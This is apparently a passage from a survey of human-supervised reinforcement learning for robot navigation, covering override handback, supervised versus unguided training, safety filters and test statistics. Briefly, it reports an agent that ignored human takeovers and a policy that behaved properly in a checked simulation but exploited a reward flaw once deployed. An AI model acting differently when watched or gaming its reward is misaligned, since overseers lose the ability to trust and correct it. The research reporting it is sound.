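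Indifference was harmful in the other task, where an agent could drink whisky for a small reward but would then make many random moves. The two learners that had left the button alone drank the whisky because they did not account for later changes to their actions. A robot that ignores takeovers in this way might also ignore the risk of damaging its own steering.

### The moment of handback

A takeover can also disrupt a policy after training. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, using a simulated drone that crossed a 20-metre square among ten other moving aircraft. The drone flew at a constant 1.5 metres a second and controlled only its turning. It saw at most the three nearest aircraft, often with outdated positions, and its destination was visible for half a second, then hidden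 for four.

The drone therefore needed a memory, so its policy was a recurrent network, which carries a group of numbers called the *hidden state* from one step to the next. A policy without memory reached the destination only about 10 per cent of the time, even with just three other aircraft. During an override, the network keeps updating its hidden state while someone else flies. After two seconds, the drone has travelled three metres along a path its policy didn't choose, and the policy has to continue from there with the updated hidden state.

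The team measured the effect by flying each scene twice from the same starting conditions, once with an override and once without. They excluded pairs with a collision during the override or in the next 1.5 seconds, so that they would not blame the policy for the supervisor's flying. In a further test, they copied the hidden state from the interrupted flight into the uninterrupted one, leaving the drone's position and observations unchanged. Collisions rose by 4.6 per cent, so the altered hidden state caused harm by itself, in addition to the harm from the change of course.

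One long override was worse than several short ones. In 48 per cent of all pairs, the flight with a continuous two-second override failed while the matching flight without an override succeeded. With four half-second overrides, the figure was 30 per cent. Erasing the robot's memory when it regained control made collisions more frequent, because this also erased useful information.

What helped was telling the network at every step what it had last proposed and whether someone had overridden it. The team tried three designs that combine this information with the drone's other observations in different ways. All the networks, including the standard one, trained with random overrides:

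| | Standard network | The three new designs |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions after handback | 15% | 4–6% |
| Missions lost because of an override | 23% | 7–14% |
| Missions lost, with a human operator | 65% | 21–25% |

The best results were 74 per cent fewer collisions and 69 per cent fewer lost missions, with no loss of performance in flights without overrides. The last row comes from one operator and 40 flights per design, so it is only a rough guide to how the drone would cope with people. The benefit also depended on the design. When a program took over every time another aircraft came within two metres, the version with a separate memory for overrides did little better than the standard network.

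### Testing without help

A test in which the supervisor can still intervene measures how well the robot and supervisor perform together. Wang and colleagues' drone trained without the imitation loss performed acceptably under supervision but collided on 42 per cent of its flights alone. To find out what the robot has learned, the tester has to remove the supervisor's help, which is easy in simulation.

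Running a real robot without human intervention could be dangerous, but a physical safeguard can limit the damage without steering the robot. A delivery robot can drive slowly beside a padded barrier instead of an open kerb, and a drone can fly on a tether among foam obstacles. Touching the barrier or pulling the tether tight counts as a failure. If a person needs to hold a stop button, each press should end the run and count as a failure too, although the result then depends partly on how nervous that person is.

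The test conditions should also resemble normal use, so a robot that has always trained with someone walking behind it needs tests with nobody there. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tasks, a supervisor checked the agent's policy in a simulation before letting it act for real. The evolutionary algorithm found a policy that did the task properly in the simulation but exploited a flaw in the reward outside the simulation.

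If people can still override the robot after training, tests should also cover what happens when they hand back control, because an override that prevents one collision may cause another a few seconds later. Conrad and colleagues' paired flights offer a model for such tests.

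## How much safer, faster and steadier is training with a person than without one?

A robot that drives well by itself after training may have crashed hundreds of times while learning, or taken up weeks of a supervisor's time. Finding out whether the supervisor was worth having requires comparing the training itself with and without a supervisor.

*Harm during training* is the number of collisions before training ends. The total measures how much damage is done in training one robot, and the number per 1,000 steps measures how dangerous an hour of training is. *Data and time* are the number of steps the robot practises, the number of steps the person drives and the hours the person must be present. *Variation* is how much the results differ when a team repeats the training with different random seeds or a different supervisor, usually reported as a standard deviation.

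### The same roads with and without a supervisor

When Li and colleagues tested HACO in the MetaDrive simulator, they trained five other algorithms without a person for a million steps each. They trained all six in 50 scenes and tested them in 50 others. SAC and PPO, two standard algorithms, lost reward for every collision. The other three had to keep the average number of collisions per drive below one. SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian raise the collision penalty while the average exceeds this limit, and CPO builds the limit into each update.

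Peng and colleagues later tested PVP in the same simulator, with a person at a keyboard, and added a third standard algorithm, TD3. The table combines both papers' results, with standard deviations where the teams repeated the training:

| Method | Training steps | Collisions in training | Per 1,000 steps | Test drives completed | Collisions per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 2,760 ± 950 | 2.8 | 82% ± 18 | 0.73 |
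| PPO | 1,000,000 | 24,340 ± 3,560 | 24.3 | 69% ± 8 | 3.41 |
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 ± 620 | 1.7 | 70% ± 9 | 0.47 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,840 ± 490 | 1.8 | 73% ± 29 | 0.72 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 11,640 ± 4,160 | 11.6 | 51% ± 17 | 1.18 |
| CPO | 1,000,000 | 4,360 ± 2,220 | 4.4 | 21% ± 29 | 1.71 |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 ± 11 | 1.0 | 83% ± 4 | 0.79 |
| PVP | 40,000 | 77 ± 9 | 1.9 | 86% ± 4 | 0.90 |

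(The simulator adds one for every step in which the car touches something, so one long scrape can count several times.)

In the HACO and PVP experiments, supervision made training safer mainly by making it shorter. HACO's car had 92 times fewer collisions in training than SAC's, but its training was 33 times shorter, and per step it collided 2.8 times less often. PVP's car had 23 times fewer collisions than TD3's in total, but slightly more per step.

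The rates per step probably understate what the supervisor prevented. An unguided car crashes most at the beginning, and its average over a million steps includes a long period when it already drives fairly well. A fairer comparison would use the first 30,000 steps of each method, but the tables give only totals.

Human supervision made training safer and shorter, but after training the supervised cars were no safer than the best of the unguided cars. They collided less often than cars trained with PPO, PPO-Lagrangian or CPO. HACO's car completed about as many test drives as SAC's and collided about as often. PVP's car collided almost twice as often as TD3's but completed more drives.

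HACO's training took about 50 minutes, and the person drove for 14 of them. At the same speed, a million steps would take 28 hours. In the CARLA simulator, HACO's car completed 35 per cent of its drives in an unfamiliar town after 8,000 steps, while PPO needed 500,000 steps to do as well. In a driving task built on the video game Grand Theft Auto V, PVP needed 20,000 steps, 1,200 of them taken by a person, to learn what TD3 learned in 300,000. PPL later cut training time in MetaDrive to 12 minutes. PVP4Real's robots learned to navigate a real corridor in about 15 minutes, but the study did not include an unguided robot for comparison.

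### What a fallible supervisor can guarantee

Peng and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the mixed policy does something the person doesn't want, which may be a collision or just inconsiderate driving. The limit depends on three numbers:

- κ is the share of steps at which the robot does something undesired and the person fails to step in.
- ε is the probability that the person's own action is undesired.
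- ψ is the intervention rate by steps.

At any step, either the robot's bad action gets through, or the person is driving and makes a mistake. Adding up these chances over time, with discount factor γ, gives

expected number of undesired actions (discounted) ≤ (κ + ε × ψ) ÷ (1 − γ).

Suppose a delivery robot makes ten decisions a second and starts to veer towards the kerb once a minute. A supervisor who takes 0.3 seconds to react lets through three undesired actions in every 600, so κ is 0.005. If the supervisor drives 30 per cent of the steps and makes two mistakes per thousand steps driven, the numerator is 0.005 + 0.002 × 0.3 = 0.0056. Dividing by 1 − γ, with γ = 0.99, gives a limit of 0.56. If nobody supervises the robot and one in ten of its actions is undesired, the corresponding number is 10.

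Without discounting, the same numbers give these limits:

| Supervisor | κ | ε | ψ | Undesired actions per 1,000 steps, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | – | 0 | 100 |
| Quick and skilled | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.3 | 5.6 |
| Quick but clumsy | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 11 |
| Slow but skilled | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.3 | 10.6 |

The quick and skilled supervisor prevents about 94 per cent of the undesired actions. Perfect driving by the supervisor would only lower the limit from 5.6 to 5 per cent, because the remaining undesired actions happen before the person can react. Most actions during that time do no damage, but a robot already close to the kerb has no margin for them.

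The formula multiplies ε by ψ, which is valid only if the person's error rate during takeovers is no higher than ε. People tend to take over in the hardest situations, so a team would have to measure ε there rather than in ordinary driving. The limit also applies only while the person is on duty.

The supervisor's controls seem to affect how many collisions the supervisor prevents. In 40,000 steps with PVP, the car collided 12 times when the supervisor used a steering wheel, 21 times with a gamepad and 76 times with a keyboard. With HACO, the numbers were 42, 55 and 130. Most of these are single runs, but a person who drove every step in the keyboard comparison also collided 39 times in 30,000 steps, or 1.3 times per 1,000. That is not far below the 1.9 during PVP's training with a keyboard, and it is hard to make training much safer than the supervisor's own driving.

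Even HACO had 30 collisions in 50 minutes, or one every 100 seconds, which nobody would accept on a real road. People probably drive less carefully in a simulator, so this rate may overstate the danger, but Li and colleagues' experiment can't show by how much.

### Crashing where it is free

The strongest argument for training without a person is that a million steps in a simulator injure nobody and take up nobody's time. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes Gigaflow, a simulator in which many copies of a driving policy practise on the same roads. The resulting policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, a level the paper's own policies did not reach. Gigaflow can simulate far more driving than any supervisor could watch because it represents the road as lanes and vehicles instead of raw sensor data.

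Policies trained in simulation increasingly work on real robots without further learning. *QuadVerse* (2026) reconstructed a real scene in a simulator and corrected the simulated motors to match the real ones. Its four-legged robot reached the goal in 92 per cent of 200 simulated attempts and 84 per cent of 25 real ones. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) reports success rates of 100, 83 and 67 per cent in three real arenas for a drone trained only in simulation.

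Unguided learners can also benefit from collisions that a supervisor would prevent. Most simulators end an attempt at the first collision. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, let a simulated robot continue from where it was after the first collision and reset it only after the second. Each collision still carried a 10-point penalty. After 50,000 steps, the robot reached its goal in 80 per cent of attempts in an unfamiliar environment, compared with 74 per cent under the usual rule, averaged over ten training runs. This modest gain comes from extra practice in the spots where a careful supervisor would take over. The drone in *SIGN* (2025) was also free to collide in simulation, because enforcing safety would have hindered exploration in narrow rooms. It got a separate safety module only for its real flights.

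Policies trained in simulation work less well when the real world contains something the simulator lacked. In *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged Sensor Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026), a wheeled robot succeeded in 60 per cent of its indoor trials and 40 per cent of its outdoor ones. One thing it hit outdoors was a small square kerb, a kind of obstacle it had never met in training. People are even harder to simulate. *SPACeR* (2025) points out that driving policies that practise only against copies of themselves may behave in ways human drivers don't expect. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026) therefore recommends learning on the real robot for interactions with pedestrians and for the grip of tyres on the road. Its method adapts a trained policy without losing the skills the policy already has.

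### Robots that practise alone

A real robot can also practise without a supervisor if its crashes are cheap. Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues (2023), in *FastRLAP*, taught a car one tenth of normal size to race around real courses using a camera. The practice worked as follows:

1. A person drove one slow lap, and software picked a few checkpoints from it.
2. The car drove towards the next checkpoint. Its reward was its speed in that direction, minus penalties for colliding or getting stuck.
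3. When it hit something, or moved less than half a metre in three seconds, a simple script chose a random steering angle and reversed a short distance.
4. Each update used equal amounts of data from the slow lap and from the car's own practice.

The network that processed the camera images had already learned from recordings of another robot, which people had driven slowly through other places. Lap times, in seconds, and collisions were:

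| Course | Person's slow lap | Car's best lap | Expert's lap | Collisions per lap at the end (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor A | 54 | 32.7 | 25 | 0 |
| Indoor B | 70 | 44.2 | 43 | 3 |
| Indoor C | 17 | 10.9 | 7 | 0 |
| Outdoor D | 43 | 17.1 | 18 | 0 |
| Outdoor E | 160 | 62.1 | 40 | 3 |

The practice typically took less than 20 minutes, about as long as PVP4Real's training. The experts had the advantage of watching the car from outside. On course C, a person who saw only the view from the car needed 14.4 seconds for a typical lap and collided twice, while the trained car needed 13.3 seconds and didn't collide.

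Nobody stepped in during practice, but the person's slow lap mattered a great deal. When Stachowicz and colleagues left it out of the training data on course C, the typical lap took 62.6 seconds, with 12 collisions. The car's top speed was also limited, to 3.5 metres a second indoors, and it could back away from anything it hit. A full-sized car, or a robot among pedestrians, couldn't practise this way.

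Gandhi and colleagues deliberately crashed their drone to collect training data. It flew straight in a random direction until it hit something, returned to its starting point and chose another direction. In 40 hours of flying in 20 indoor environments, it crashed about once every 12.5 seconds. Its hulls were cheap to replace. A network then learned to distinguish images taken early in a flight from those taken just before a crash. To steer, the drone applied this network to the left, middle and right of its camera image and turned towards the side that looked safer.

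The drone flew further between collisions than human pilots in two of six test environments and less far in the other four. Each figure is an average of five flights, and the pilots saw only the drone's camera image. At a corner with glass doors, the drone flew 27.9 metres on average, compared with 84.0 for the pilots and 3.1 for a method that estimated distances from the image. The drone had flown into glass during training and had probably learned what glass looks like, an opportunity few supervised robots get. The data for *DevGRU* (2026), a navigation method for indoor robots, also include collisions from real drives.

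### Software in place of the supervisor

An automatic safety filter can also prevent collisions during training. Suppose a delivery robot moves at 1 metre a second, needs 50 centimetres to stop, and is 55 centimetres from a wall. If it drives straight on for another tenth of a second, it will be 45 centimetres from the wall and unable to stop in time. The filter simulates this in advance and brakes instead.

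*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* tested a filter of this kind on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. Over five training runs per task, of 100,000 and 150,000 steps, the car never hit anything. It also scored at least as well as cars trained without the filter, and it learned faster on the circle because the filter prevented a lot of useless practice near the wall. The κ in Peng and colleagues' formula was zero, which no human supervisor can achieve.

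This filter used an exact simulator to look ahead, and the walls and pillars never moved. A second version, which used a neural network to estimate whether a situation was safe, allowed some collisions, though fewer than without a filter. On a real pavement, a filter would also depend on sensors that may miss a glass door, and it would have to predict what pedestrians will do.

In harder tasks, a filter can also make the robot less successful. *SAGE* (2026) trained several simulated robots to carry a load together. Adding a filter reduced the steps with a collision from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand, but the success rate fell from 67.3 to 59.3 per cent. A better training method raised the success rate to 71.0 per cent, with 0.5 collision steps per thousand. These results are consistent with the proof that filters don't reduce performance, because the proof assumes a perfect filter and unlimited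 training.

Like a human supervisor, a filter can leave the robot dependent on it. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a simulated robot trained with only a filter did much worse once the filter was off, but one whose reward also reflected the filter's safety rule still reached its goal. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, explain that a filter hides the consequences of unsafe actions and keeps near-collisions out of the training data. They therefore generate artificial near-collisions and train the policy to copy what the filter would do in those situations. Their robots had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without the filter.

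### Is the comparison fair?

Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. HACO, for example, did far worse in Peng and colleagues' experiments than in those of Li and colleagues, who developed it. PPO's results in CARLA also differed. It completed 35 per cent of its drives after 500,000 steps in Li and colleagues' paper and none after a million in Peng and colleagues', although the two papers used different test routes. Both papers report identical results for SAC and PPO in MetaDrive, so the later paper doesn't independently confirm them.

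Short training runs also put unguided learners at a disadvantage. TD3 was far behind PVP after 300,000 steps in MetaDrive but completed 70 per cent of its drives after a million. In the test of safety filters, CPO scored poorly on the goal task after 100,000 steps but eventually caught up with more training. Comparing methods after a fixed number of steps is right if practice is limited, but in a simulator an unguided learner could practise for longer.

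The MetaDrive comparison also omits an important kind of learner, one that combines recorded human driving with a reward and its own practice, as Stachowicz and colleagues' car did after a single slow lap. Li and colleagues recorded an hour of good human driving but gave it only to learners that had either no reward or no practice. A learner with all three might have closed much of the gap in training steps, though it would still have collided without a supervisor.

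HACO and PVP used real people as supervisors, but many other experiments used a program, which probably makes supervised training look safer than it would be with an ordinary person. IARL's training even left out the flights in which the simulated supervisor failed to prevent a collision.

### What an hour of attention is worth

Papers on supervised training usually report how many steps the person controlled, but seldom how much time the person spent in total. PVP's supervisors first had to complete at least ten successful practice drives. HG-DAgger and IWR, two of the methods in Li and colleagues' comparison, needed 30,000 steps of human driving before supervised training could begin.

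At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, a supervisor for HACO's 50 minutes of training would cost $25. Training with the supervisor led to about 2,730 fewer collisions than SAC, so each avoided collision would cost less than one cent. That would be well worth paying if the collisions involved a real car, or even a cheap drone. In a simulator, where collisions cost nothing, the supervisor is the most expensive part of the experiment. Whether a supervisor is worth the money therefore depends mostly on whether the training has to take place on a real machine. The economic case also gets weaker as dangers become rarer, because the supervisor can then have to watch for months or years, according to Saunders and colleagues' estimate.

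Practice without a supervisor has a price as well. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, recorded the time, joint movement and human help that each attempt cost a small robot arm, which moved a cube to a tray and back. In its first ten-minute session, failed attempts took up 56 per cent of the time in which the policies controlled the arm. Telrandhe and Sharma propose choosing what to practise by

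value of an attempt = improvement in skill − weighted cost of time, wear and human help.

They have not yet tested this rule on the arm. In a preliminary comparison, asking a person for help after two failures in a row saved no robot time, because a new attempt was just as likely to succeed after a failure as at any other time. A similar record for a navigating robot would let researchers directly compare an hour of supervision with an hour of unguided practice.

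### How steady is the training?

In MetaDrive, the success rates of the supervised methods HACO and PVP had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, compared with 8 to 29 points for the unguided learners. But Li and colleagues trained HACO only three times. If the results follow a normal distribution, three runs with a standard deviation of 4 are compatible with a true value from 2 to 25. For SAC, with five runs and a standard deviation of 18, the range is 11 to 52. HACO is probably steadier than SAC, but the evidence is weak because the two ranges overlap. The stability of HG-DAgger and IWR can't be estimated because they had only one run each.

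A human supervisor also adds variation beyond that from a simulator's random numbers. One person supervised each of HACO's runs, and the results don't show how much the outcome depended on who it was. Five students took part in PVP's experiments, but Peng and colleagues don't report success rates for each student. The forty-person driving study compared practised and unpractised supervisors, but had too few people in each group to settle whether practice made a difference.

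Performance may also rise and fall within a training run. Peng and colleagues report the best version of each policy, which hides such swings. These swings may matter more than the differences between runs for a robot that keeps learning while it works.

The evidence for the alternatives is also uneven. The cars trained with a safety filter varied little across five runs. Stachowicz and colleagues report only one set of lap times per course, so it is unclear how often their car would learn equally well if training were repeated.

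### Accidents too rare to count

Tests on real robots are usually too small to measure how often a rare accident happens. PVP4Real's robot passed all 20 of its emergency-stop trials, but a robot that fails one time in seven would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 20. *QuadVerse*'s 21 successes in 25 trials are consistent with a true success rate between about 65 and 94 per cent. Gadipudi and colleagues ran 1,800 simulated episodes without a collision, but even that many can only rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a collision rate above about one in 600.

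If no accidents happen in n trials, the true accident rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95 per cent confidence. To show that a delivery robot injures someone less than once in 100,000 kilometres, a company would therefore have to drive it for about 300,000 kilometres without an injury. FlowPilot's real-world tests, among the longest with a human supervisor, covered about 20 kilometres.

Comparing two training methods also takes many trials. If robots trained with one method crash in 2 per cent of drives and robots trained with the other crash in 1 per cent, a team would need about 2,300 drives with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Simulators can provide that many drives, but they may leave out the situations in which the real robot would crash.
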